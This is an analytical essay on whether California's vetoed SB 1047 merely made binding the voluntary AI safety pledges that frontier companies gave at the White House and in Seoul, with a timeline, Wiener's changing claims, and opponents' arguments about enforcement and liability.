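# Did California's SB 1047 only make AI companies' voluntary safety pledges binding?

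## SB 1047 and the voluntary pledges that preceded it

California's Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, would have placed legal safety duties on the companies that build the largest AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wrote it. Both houses of the Legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Because the bill never took effect, claims about what it would have done rest on its text.

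Several of the companies SB 1047 targeted had already made voluntary safety pledges, first at the White House in July 2023 and again at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Wiener described his bill as a light-touch measure that wrote those pledges into law, but opponents thought it did much more.

### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023 President Biden hosted seven companies at the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. His administration had negotiated eight voluntary commitments with them. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, preserves the fact sheet summarising these commitments as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). In September the White House announced eight more signatories: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. Apple became the sixteenth on 26 July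 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024), while SB 1047 was before the State Assembly.

*Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, the White House's full text of the pledges, covers subjects ranging from the security of unreleased models to watermarks on AI-generated video and research into bias. The first commitment is to red-teaming, or testing a system by deliberately trying to make it do harmful things. A tester might try to get a chatbot to help design a biological weapon or find a security hole in a company's network. The signatories agreed to do some of this testing themselves and have independent experts do the rest.

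Where a commitment refers to particular models, it applies only to generative models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", which included GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2. People in the field use "frontier models" to mean the most capable general-purpose models of the day, so the models that qualify keep changing. A new model that only equalled GPT-4 would have fallen outside these commitments.

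Legally, the document is a statement of intent. It includes no penalties, inspectors or role for the courts, so each company judges whether it has kept its word. The day the pledges were announced, the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow a set of A.I. safety rules* (2023) that some of the commitments called for third-party oversight without detailing who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

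The White House, however, called the pledges "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and the companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. That helps Wiener's case somewhat, since the signatories had accepted in writing that regulation might follow. But they had not agreed to any particular regulation, and the administration mentioned executive action and bipartisan legislation but not a state statute.

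Biden's executive order on AI is separate from the voluntary commitments. The administration was still drafting the order when companies made the commitments in July 2023, and Biden issued it that October. As GZERO Media (2024) described it, the order directed federal agencies to begin writing rules, whereas the commitments were companies' promises about their own conduct. The White House later wrote that the order "built on" the commitments. Some press accounts confused the two. *Apple joins US voluntary commitments for responsible AI innovation* (2024), an Anadolu Agency story in The Express Tribune, described the commitments as part of the order.

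The difference matters for SB 1047 because the bill also drew on concepts from the order, according to Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog. Codifying means turning an existing practice or promise into a legal duty, so a provision that came from the order codifies a company's promise only if some company had also made that promise. A later administration revoked the order before its threshold for the next generation of models had applied to any model, according to the newsletter article *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order*.

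### The Seoul commitments

The British and South Korean governments announced the second set of pledges, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. Sixteen organisations had agreed to them. The list in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* includes all seven of the original White House group, along with Cohere and IBM from the second round. The other seven were new to this kind of pledge: G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, Zhipu.ai from China, and Elon Musk's xAI. The official page for the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that more organisations had joined by February 2025.

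Part of the text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) repeats the White House list almost item by item. Each organisation also promised to publish a safety framework, its own document setting out how it tests for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. The signatories agreed to define in advance the level of risk they would consider intolerable and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not bring its risks below that level.

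Some companies already had such a document. OpenAI's head of global affairs pointed to the Preparedness Framework her company had adopted in 2023. The others had until the next summit, in France in early 2025, to publish one. The Legislature voted on SB 1047 in August 2024, three months after the companies promised to publish frameworks and months before the deadline.

The Seoul text is no more enforceable than its predecessor. It describes the commitments as voluntary and contains no penalty or complaint procedure. Signatories promise to be open about how they carry out the commitments, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information. They also promise to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in checking their adherence. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that its journalists asked the responsible British department when it would push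 for mandatory commitments, and the department replied that the agreements "speak for themselves".

Some people who welcomed the Seoul pledges expected laws to follow. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, said in the UK government's release that regulatory measures would have to accompany the pledges. Dan Hendrycks, then a safety adviser to xAI, said they helped "lay the foundation for concrete domestic regulation". Both men backed SB 1047. Hendrycks was not a neutral observer, because he also directed the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm was one of the bill's three sponsors.

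### What the bill covered

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) is the enrolled bill, the version the Legislature passed and sent to the Governor. It would have required a developer to adopt a written safety and security protocol before training a very large model, to assess the model for severe dangers before releasing it, and to answer to the state Attorney General for violations. The protocol is the bill's counterpart to a company's safety framework. Two definitions set the scope of these duties.

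At first, a covered model was one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (single steps of arithmetic) at a cost above $100 million, measured at average market prices for cloud computing. A model had to meet both conditions, so one past the computing threshold would not have been covered if cheaper hardware brought its cost under $100 million. The definition also included covered models that a developer had trained further, or "fine-tuned", with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. A state agency was to revise the computing thresholds each year from 2027.

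The cost condition was added later. In the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, an analysis from spring 2024, computing power above 10^26 operations was enough for a model to meet the definition. Whether a model counts as "frontier" under the pledges depends on what competitors have released, while anyone with the training records and a price list could work out whether the bill covered it.

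Critical harm was the bill's name for the disasters it was meant to prevent:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- mass casualties or damage on the same scale from a model that acts with little human supervision, in ways that would be a serious crime if a person did them;
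- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

SB 1047's definition of critical harm excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. It also excluded most of what people complain about in AI products. Bias, privacy and deepfakes appear in the White House commitments, but none of them was a critical harm on its own under the bill.

### From outline to veto

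Senator Scott Wiener's first attempt was SB 294, which he made public in September 2023, less than two months after the White House announcement. It was an intent bill, which states what the Legislature means to do so that lawmakers can collect comments before they write the full text. Wiener's office explained in *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation* that the outline would have required companies at the frontier to present plans covering the risks they were testing for and the measures they would take at signs of danger. A reviewing body would have assessed the plans and carried out audits where needed.

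SB 1047 followed on 7 February 2024. Senator Scott Wiener's office announced it in *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, which mentions the federal executive order and the companies' voluntary commitments side by side, as separate things. According to the announcement, the bill would help "codify" the best practice emerging from a new consortium at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. By August, Wiener was applying the word to the companies' own promises.

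*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), on the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy, lists ten amended versions of SB 1047 between introduction and enrolment. The Senate first passed the bill on 21 May by 32 votes to 1. It met more resistance in the Assembly. Among other changes, the last two rounds of amendment, on 19 and 22 August, narrowed the Attorney General's power to sue before any harm had occurred.

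The Assembly then passed the bill on 28 August by 48 to 16, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day by 30 to 9. Announcements from Senator Scott Wiener's office give slightly different counts, 49 to 15 in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and 29 to 9 in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*.

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, gave three main reasons for his veto. First, he wrote, the bill singled out models by cost and computing power, when smaller specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous, so it could give the public "a false sense of security". Second, it ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. Third, it was not based on empirical analysis of where AI systems and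 their capabilities were heading.

Newsom agreed with Wiener on much else, including that safety protocols "must be adopted" and that the consequences for bad actors had to be clear and enforceable. He also accepted that a California-only approach might be warranted. His veto message does not mention the companies' pledges, so it does not help settle whether the bill merely codified them.

On the same day, Newsom named Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Tino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, to help the state work out an alternative (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI*, 2024). Cuéllar had publicly welcomed the Seoul commitments in May.

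### The order of events

| Date | Company pledges and federal action | California |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | Seven companies announce the White House commitments | |
| September 2023 | Eight more companies join | Wiener publishes the SB 294 outline |
| October 2023 | Biden issues the executive order | |
| 7 February 2024 | | Wiener introduces SB 1047 |
| 21 May 2024 | Sixteen organisations agree to the Seoul commitments | Senate first passes SB 1047 |
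| 26 July 2024 | Apple joins the White House commitments | |
| 19 and 22 August 2024 | | Assembly adopts its last amendments |
| 28 and 29 August 2024 | | Assembly and Senate hold the final votes |
| 29 September 2024 | | Newsom vetoes the bill |
| Early 2025 | Seoul safety frameworks fall due | |

A bill can codify only commitments that already exist. The White House commitments came before every version of SB 1047, and Wiener's office cited voluntary commitments of that kind when he introduced it. It is therefore fair to ask, clause by clause, how much of the bill comes from them.

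Wiener cannot have drafted the bill from the Seoul commitments, which came more than three months after its introduction, on the day the Senate first approved it. Five of the ten amended versions came after Seoul, so some details may have been borrowed. But the bill's central idea, a written plan stating in advance which dangers a company tests for and how it will respond, was already in the SB 294 outline eight months before the summit. The bill and the Seoul text more likely resemble each other because both drew on ideas about safety planning already in circulation.

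Wiener's claim could still be true, because a law can codify a promise made while the bill was pending if the legal duty and the promise have the same content. But for the Seoul pledges, the claim has to rest on a comparison of the two texts, because the history alone cannot support it.

Nobody in the dispute thought the pledges were already binding. In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener said that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public". Fortune (2024) likewise reported that the companies had made voluntary commitments and that the bill would introduce legal obligations. The disagreement was over how much making the pledges binding would change.

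Wiener claimed that SB 1047 "codifies commitments that the largest AI companies have already voluntarily made". His opponents replied that a promise a company interprets for itself becomes a different obligation once the Attorney General can sue over it and a court decides what it requires.

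## The case that the bill only made existing promises binding

Supporters of SB 1047 argued that the largest AI companies had little ground to oppose a bill whose main duties they had already accepted in public. No single document contains the whole argument. Its parts come from Wiener's letters, an Assembly committee's analysis and a letter by two former OpenAI employees. In its strongest form, it goes as follows:

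1. The companies that the bill would have covered had promised to test their models for severe dangers, protect them from theft and publish their safety plans.
2. SB 1047 would have required substantially the same things.
3. A company that kept its promises would therefore have had little more to do under the bill.
4. Promises that nobody can enforce tend to weaken when a company's leaders change or its competition grows.

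If all of this is true, a company that intended to keep its promises had little reason to oppose a law that held it and its competitors to them.

### What the companies had promised

The pledges were fairly specific about testing. Companies that signed the White House commitments agreed to give significant attention in their red-teaming to whether a model could copy itself, control physical equipment, help someone exploit security holes, or make chemical or biological weapons easier to build. These risks are close to the bill's list of critical harms.

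The companies also agreed to restrict access to unreleased models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training) to staff whose jobs required it. They also agreed to publish a report on each significant new model, covering their safety evaluations, except where disclosing dangerous capabilities would be irresponsible.

The bill's safety and security protocol was a plan written in advance, not a report on a finished model. For this plan, the argument has to rely on the safety frameworks promised in Seoul. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, quotes a related promise from the Seoul text, under which signatories were to assess risks "across the AI lifecycle", including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training.

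But some developers had signed no pledge, and for them all of the bill's duties would have been new. In a letter of 1 July 2024 to Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), two investment firms that opposed the bill, Wiener stressed that it would apply to any developer that built a large enough model and did business in California, wherever it had its headquarters. The campaign for the bill posted the letter on its website as SafeSecureAI's *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024).

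Senator Scott Wiener counted making existing promises binding in the bill's favour. In SafeSecureAI's *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024), he wrote that many developers already tested for catastrophic capabilities and that his goal was to make sure all of them did. His office made a similar point in 2025 when promoting his next AI safety bill, SB 53, which it said would codify the voluntary commitments "to establish a level playing field". A company that keeps its promises benefits from such a law because its competitors can no longer get ahead by skipping the tests.

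### How Wiener's wording changed

During 2024 Wiener described the overlap between his bill and the companies' conduct in at least four ways.

| Date | Occasion | Wiener's words | What he compared the bill with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May | Open letter to the AI community | Today's testing "would substantially meet the requirements of SB 1047" | What companies were already doing |
| 1 July | Letter to Y Combinator and a16z | The bill makes "these and other important safety requirements a matter of law" | The White House commitments |
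| 21 August | Reply to OpenAI's opposition | The bill asks large labs "to do what they've already committed to doing" | A promise to test for catastrophic risk |
| 29 August | Press release on final passage | The bill "codifies commitments that the largest AI companies have already voluntarily made" | Commitments he did not name |

These statements support two claims. The stronger claim is that the companies had already promised everything in the bill, so it would have added only enforcement. The weaker claim is that the bill would have made a core of existing promises binding and added other duties.

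The July wording supports only the weak claim, because Wiener wrote "and other". In the same letter he gave an example of an additional duty, being able to shut down a model still in the developer's possession. In May he also listed transparent pricing for cloud computing and identity checks on customers who buy very large amounts of it. None of these three duties appears in the White House commitments.

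In May he compared the bill with what companies were already doing, not with what they had promised. A company can run a test it never promised to run, and can stop running it without breaking its word. The May statement is therefore evidence that the bill would have been easy to comply with, but much weaker evidence that it made existing promises binding. The statement also covers only testing, and even there "substantially" allows for some difference between what companies did and what the bill required.

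PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill* reported Wiener's statement of 21 August, which sounds like the strong claim. But Wiener went on to say that the labs had committed to "test their large models for catastrophic safety risk". He could equate the bill with that promise because he had reduced the bill to its testing requirement.

"Codifies commitments" is compatible with the weak claim, since a bill that codifies some commitments may also do other things. But the press release also called the bill "light touch", so most readers would probably have taken the phrase to mean that the companies had already agreed to everything in the bill.

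So Wiener's claim became more sweeping as the final vote approached, but changes to the bill partly justify this. The enrolled bill no longer included the pricing rules. Brice (2024), in *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger*, reported that the latest amendments had also removed a proposed state body to oversee AI models and replaced criminal penalties for lying to the government with civil ones.

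Other amendments made the bill more demanding. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) proposed independent audits from 2028, and the enrolled bill moved the start date to 2026. The bill that Wiener said "codifies commitments" was therefore narrower than the May version in some ways and broader in others.

The enrolled bill's opening findings, in which the California Legislature gave its reasons for acting, cover AI's benefits, its possible use in creating weapons and the state's role, but do not mention the pledges. Elsewhere, the bill would have required developers to consider "industry best practices" and guidance from federal agencies. Wiener used the word "codifies" to describe the bill, but a court would have had to apply its duties as written, whatever the companies had promised.

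### How much more a company would have had to do

The Assembly committee called the bill's requirements "not onerous". It wrote in June that the risk assessments broadly matched national and international guidelines, as well as procedures that the developers "already claim to implement".

The bill's design gives this view some support. Companies would have written their own protocols and assessed their own models, and they would not have needed a licence to release them. The bill's main standard was reasonable care, meaning the care a careful person would take in the same position. To decide whether a developer had met it, a court could have compared the developer's protocol with those of companies that had built comparably powerful models. A company that did as much as its peers could have used that as evidence of reasonable care, although the California Legislature made such comparisons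 "relevant but not conclusive".

Wiener also argued that the risk of being sued was not new, pointing out in both letters that anyone harmed by an AI model could already sue its developer under ordinary California law. But in July he added that the Attorney General could sue under SB 1047 only if a catastrophe had occurred, which understated the bill's reach. In May he had described a power to stop a release that posed an imminent threat to public safety. The Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024), written in support of the bill, also explained that a court could order a company to deal with an unreasonable risk before any critical harm occurred.

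Statements from two companies suggested that the duties were manageable. Anthropic concluded that the bill "presents a feasible compliance burden", as quoted in Saunders and Kokotajlo's *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024). Imbue, which thought it might one day build a covered model, called itself proof that frontier developers could "implement robust safety practices while remaining competitive", in a letter quoted on SafeSecureAI's *Support for SB 1047*.

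Neither statement fully supports the claim that there was "little more to do". A requirement can be feasible and still add a new burden. Imbue was describing safety practices in general, and it had not yet built a model large enough for the bill to cover.

### Why a promise might not last

Wiener argued that California needed the law even if the companies were already doing most of what it required, because they might stop. In May he wrote that the pressure to move quickly at the expense of safety would grow with investment and competition. In July he warned that voluntary commitments "may shift and change as companies change leadership and face new competitive pressures".

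The Assembly committee made a similar case by opening its analysis with "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", a June 2024 open letter from current and former employees of frontier AI companies. The signatories wrote that the companies had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" and "weak obligations" to share what they knew about AI's risks. The committee said the bill sought to strengthen those obligations, which goes further than making them law unchanged.

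These are predictions about incentives, and the companies' later conduct is a better test of them. But that conduct is hard to assess. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found the commitments in twelve developers' published frameworks too vague for anyone to tell easily whether the companies had kept them.

The prediction also complicates the claim that the bill would have cost little to a company that kept its promises. If competition makes promises expensive to keep, a law that enforces them will be expensive in the situations it is meant for. Suppose a developer has promised a month of safety tests and a competitor is about to release a similar model. Keeping the promise costs the developer a month of sales. It can cut the tests short and accept some bad publicity if the pledge is voluntary, but it would also risk a lawsuit if the pledge were legally enforceable.

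Supporters can fairly reply that the company had already agreed to bear this cost and that the competitor would have to run its own tests too. But "little more to do" then means little beyond what the company had promised. The bill might still have cost the company a good deal compared with what it would actually have done under pressure.

### What other supporters said

Many of the bill's best-known supporters made a different case for it. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who had worked at Google, said it was critical to have "legislation with real teeth". Senator Scott Wiener's office used the quotation in both its February release introducing the bill and its August release on final passage. Hinton wanted enforcement, which the pledges lacked. That fits the claim that only enforcement was new, but it also implies that enforcement was a large change.

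In the February release, Yoshua Bengio said that AI systems beyond a certain level of capability could endanger the public and should therefore be "properly tested and subject to appropriate safety measures". This argument was about the models and would have applied even if no company had pledged anything. He called the bill a practical approach and a major step towards the requirements he had recommended to legislators.

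The bill's three sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. The campaign's Q&A, SafeSecureAI's *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, makes a cautious version of the codification argument, saying that many leading developers already did "similar" testing and disclosure and that the White House commitments called for "similar actions".

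The sponsors' representatives were sometimes more ambitious. When the bill passed, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund said that its testing requirements and guardrails would drive both safety and innovation. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action said it was "long past due" to hold Big Tech accountable for its "unchecked power". After the veto, she added that voters "don't trust companies to prioritize safety on their own" (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates*, 2024). Anyone who hoped the bill would curb unchecked power expected it to do more than put into law what the companies were already doing.

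Two letters from former laboratory employees supported the bill. William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had both resigned from OpenAI, wrote one to Newsom and the leaders of both houses on 22 August. They argued that developers, including OpenAI, had "already largely agreed to" the bill's requirements at the White House and in Seoul. In their view, the main difference was that the bill would force developers to show the public that they were keeping these commitments, and would hold them accountable if they did not.

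The word "largely" makes this the weak claim. Saunders and Kokotajlo also praised the bill for protecting employees who report dangers to the Attorney General, a protection the White House commitments don't contain. They knew OpenAI from the inside but were also its critics, and said they had left because they no longer trusted it to develop its systems "safely, honestly, and responsibly".

On 9 September, after the Legislature had passed the bill, about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published a joint statement. According to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024), the signatories included Hinton, Jan Leike, who had co-led a safety team at OpenAI, and Rob Keele, the head of legal at xAI. The signatories called it "feasible and appropriate" for frontier companies to test whether their most powerful models could cause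 severe harm and to adopt reasonable safeguards. This supports the view that companies could do what the bill required, but it is not evidence that they had promised to do so.

### What the pledges said about future laws

The best evidence in the pledges for the codification argument is that the companies said they intended to keep them until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force. The White House also described the commitments as "designed to advance a generative AI legal and policy regime". The signatories treated their pledges as temporary until law replaced them, so they could hardly claim surprise when a legislator took up testing and security.

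The administration described the pledges as a first step towards binding obligations, but this is weaker evidence because it shows where the government thought policy should go, not what the companies intended.

The companies also accepted less than supporters of SB 1047 needed. The text refers only to the same "issues", which need not mean the same duties. A law requiring a state licence for every frontier model would cover many of the same issues as the pledges but impose far more on the companies.

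SB 1047 would not have replaced all of the pledges, since it set no rules on watermarks or research into bias. The text of the pledges does not specify what happens when a law covers only some of the issues, or whether the regulations had to be federal. The federal question became important once OpenAI explained why it opposed the bill.

### The dilemma for opponents

Saunders and Kokotajlo, who had both worked at OpenAI, wrote that the company opposed requirements "most of which OpenAI claims to voluntarily commit to", and that this raised questions about how strong its commitments were. Either the bill would have placed little extra burden on a company that opposed it, or the company did not mean its pledges.

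This argument works best if the strong claim is true. Under the weak claim, a company could fully intend to keep its pledges and still object to one of the "other" requirements, such as the annual audit. Wiener's more careful wording is easier to defend than "codifies commitments", but it lets opponents say they stand by the pledges and object only to what the bill adds.

OpenAI objected on different grounds. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that Congress should deal with the issue and that a state law would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. In its letter to Wiener, OpenAI (2024) said it had been clear about its support for federal regulation. A company can sincerely accept a duty and still want it set by one national rule instead of separate state rules.

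Wiener replied that he too would prefer a federal law but doubted that Congress would pass one. Saunders and Kokotajlo, more harshly, called the existing federal efforts and proposals "woefully inadequate" and said OpenAI knew it. If they were right, OpenAI's preference for a federal law would in practice have meant no law for some time. That is a strong objection to OpenAI's position, but it doesn't prove that the company never meant its pledges.

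A company might also be willing to promise its best efforts but unwilling to let a court decide afterwards whether those efforts were good enough. The White House text described the evaluation of models as "an open area of scientific inquiry", so an honest company could worry about being judged by a standard that nobody had settled when it ran its tests.

The dilemma does not apply to opponents who had made no pledges. Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz had signed neither set, although Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* pointed out that both firms owned stakes in OpenAI, which had signed both sets. In its reply to Wiener's July letter, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued that the bill would hinder innovation and investment and create "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles". Fei-Fei Li worried that the bill would hurt smaller developers. Wiener's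 answers to such objections, chiefly that the $100 million threshold excluded startups, do not depend on what Google or OpenAI had pledged.

Not every company that had signed the pledges opposed the bill. Elon Musk, whose company xAI had signed in Seoul, supported it, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024). Anthropic came to think the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

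The pledges did make it reasonable to ask a signatory which part of the bill went beyond its promises, or what it found unacceptable about enforcement. Wiener complained that OpenAI's letter did not criticise "a single provision of the bill". Anthropic, by contrast, had named its concerns and asked for changes before reaching its verdict, as Saunders and Kokotajlo noted.

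## The case that enforcement changes what was promised

On 26 March 2024, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024), writing for a coalition of trade associations opposed to SB 1047, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the bill was "more far-reaching than anything seen to date in voluntary commitments".

The coalition's one reason was that the bill also covered models that downstream customers had fine-tuned. The enrolled bill covered only very large and costly fine-tunes, which made this reason much weaker. The California Senate Judiciary Committee printed the coalition's statement in its analysis, but the committee itself concluded that the companies' commitments "track with" the bill's duties.

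Andreessen Horowitz had the best opportunity to answer Wiener directly. In his letter of 1 July, Wiener (2024) told the investment firm several times that the large labs had already committed to the testing his bill required. Andreessen Horowitz's (2024) 14-page reply of 2 August addresses his claims under separate headings but never mentions the White House or Seoul commitments. The firm had signed neither, and it wrote mainly on behalf of startups.

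Opponents therefore left out much of the case about the pledges, and part of it has to be reconstructed from their objections to the bill itself. Its four arguments concern the wording of the pledges, who judges whether a company has kept them, which government the companies were dealing with, and what companies will be willing to promise in future.

### When an aim becomes a duty

Some of the White House commitments are promises to make an effort. The companies agreed to "work toward" sharing information about risks and to "invest in" cybersecurity. A company that spends money on security has invested in it, even if someone later breaks in. The White House text also calls the evaluation of models an open area of scientific inquiry, and the Seoul commitments let a signatory's approach evolve.

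A law has to define when a company has broken it. Under the version of the bill that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed in June, a developer would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state. A company that reported on the fifth day would have broken the law, even if it was sincerely working toward sharing information.

The version of the bill that the same committee analyzed required developers to "refrain from" releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. After checking Merriam-Webster's definition of "refrain", the committee concluded that the clause arguably required only that a developer "try their best not to release it". Its amendments replaced the phrase with a prohibition. A pledge rarely gets this kind of scrutiny, because no penalty depends on how it is interpreted.

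The comparison of verbs is a reconstruction, but several opponents made the related argument that the bill would hold companies to standards nobody had written yet. Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, complained to Wiener of "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Lofgren (2024), the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, wrote that the bill tied liability to guidance from industry and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that "does not yet exist". Andreessen Horowitz said that auditors and the companies they audited would both struggle without standardised metrics.

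Meta's objection carries particular weight because Meta had signed both sets of pledges. It had promised to test for biological and cyber risks even though no standard specified how. The lack of a standard matters little when the promise is voluntary, because the company can use its own judgement, but it becomes a problem under a mandate, where someone else may judge differently after the company has acted.

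Wiener (2024) answered Lofgren on 11 August, citing the Seoul commitments and a detailed NIST draft from July as evidence that standards were emerging. He wrote that the bill referred to NIST standards and industry best practices so that its requirements could develop with the field, and that anyone who insisted on waiting for complete clarity would "never enact any legislation at all". The California Senate Judiciary Committee had also quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who told the US Senate in 2023 that it was "vital" for AI companies to adhere to safety requirements, including testing before release.

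Wiener's reply only partly works. The Seoul commitments require each company to write its own testing standard. In August 2024 the deadline for that was still months away and the NIST document was a draft, so a developer could not have looked up how much testing was enough.

But the legislators had already dealt with part of the problem. The March version required developers to "incorporate all covered guidance" before they could certify a model as safe, while the enrolled bill required them only to consider such guidance. Lofgren's complaint that companies would have to adhere to missing guidance therefore does not apply to the final text. On 19 August her colleagues, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), welcomed the latest amendments for adding "flexibility and clarity" but still found "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill".

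The argument from wording also applies to only some of the pledges, because others were firm promises rather than aims. The companies promised to test their models before release, and the Seoul signatories promised not to deploy a model if they could not bring its risks below their own limit.

The opponents have the stronger argument on sharing information. The Senate committee supported its comparison by quoting the White House fact sheet, in which the companies "commit to sharing information". In the full text, they agreed only to work toward it. SB 1047, with its 72-hour deadline, would have required more. The companies' promise on testing was already firm, but it was unclear how much testing would satisfy it.

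### Who decides what is enough

Under a voluntary pledge, the company decides how much testing is enough. SB 1047 would still have let the company decide first, when it wrote its safety and security protocol. But the Attorney General could have challenged that decision in court, and the court would have made the final judgment, perhaps after a disaster had shown what the tests missed.

Andreessen Horowitz criticized the standard courts would have applied. In the version the firm reviewed, a developer's protocol had to give "reasonable assurance" that its models would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill's only guidance was that this phrase did not mean full or practical certainty. The firm conceded that courts might settle the meaning over time, but argued that the uncertainty would discourage developers until then. It also argued that the Attorney General's remedies went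 "well beyond existing tort law", the rules under which injured people sue for compensation.

By late August the bill held developers to a standard of reasonable care. In the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), trade associations urged Assembly members to vote against the bill and asked whether releasing a model could ever be reasonable if the developer could not rule out later misuse by a third party. They compared the developer to an engine designer who must guarantee that nobody will ever build a dangerous car around the engine and is "automatically liable" if somebody does.

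Wiener replied that injured people could already sue, and he called the bill's liability "profoundly smaller and more narrow than existing law" because only the Attorney General could have used it. The idea of reasonable care also predated the bill. As the California Senate Judiciary Committee noted, California's Civil Code already makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of "ordinary care or skill".

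Andreessen Horowitz disputed that existing liability was so broad. It wrote that contracts govern most software, and that a customer with a contract generally cannot sue in negligence for a purely financial loss. This argument is weak for the harms the bill addressed, because most victims of a biological attack would never have agreed to the developer's terms, and death and injury are not purely financial losses.

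The firm made a stronger point when it noted that even the strictest form of product liability applies only to companies that sell or distribute a defective product. SB 1047's duties began before training. Nobody could have brought an ordinary injury claim over a poor test plan for a model that no one had used yet.

The trade associations exaggerated when they wrote of guarantees and automatic liability. The bill prohibited the release of models that posed an *unreasonable* risk, so it allowed some risk, and a developer that had taken reasonable care would have had a defence. The associations also complained that "critical harms" included automated phishing campaigns, but a campaign would have counted only if it did harm on the scale of the other critical harms in the bill.

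Their complaint about vagueness was better founded. The California Senate Judiciary Committee partly agreed in April, calling the bill's language "arguably overly vague" and worrying that so many of its definitions and standards relied on reasonableness. Later amendments made the text clearer, but they could not make a reasonableness standard precise, because such a standard is meant to leave the details of each case to a court.

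Supporters agreed with opponents that the bill would take the final judgement away from the companies, but they thought this was one of its main benefits. The Future of Life Institute told the Senate committee that Big Tech companies should not be "grading their own homework". Wiener wrote that the public should not have to rely on "voluntary, unenforceable industry commitments". The pledges left so much to judgement that it is hard to describe a change in who makes the final judgement as minor.

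What opponents objected to also suggests that they cared about the change in who would judge compliance. Google, Meta and Microsoft sent lawmakers lengthy letters, but large technology companies said little about the bill's whistleblower protections, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Lofgren supported those protections outright. If opponents had objected mainly to what the bill added to the pledges, the protections would have been an obvious target. Many of their objections were to the bill's testing and prevention duties, which overlap most with what the companies had promised.

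### The promise to test for biological weapons, read twice

A hypothetical company has signed the White House commitments and trained a model large enough for SB 1047 to cover. It has promised to red-team the model, involve independent experts, and give significant attention to whether the model makes biological weapons easier to build.

The company hires six outside biologists for two weeks. They find that the model explains published methods well and spots some errors in a laboratory plan, but gives wrong advice at two difficult steps. The company adds a filter that blocks dangerous questions, publishes a summary of the tests and releases the model.

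If we treat the promise as a pledge, the company has kept it. Independent experts tested the model, with serious attention to biology. A critic might think two weeks of testing was too short, but the pledge sets no minimum and gives nobody the authority to decide, so even one week would probably have kept the promise.

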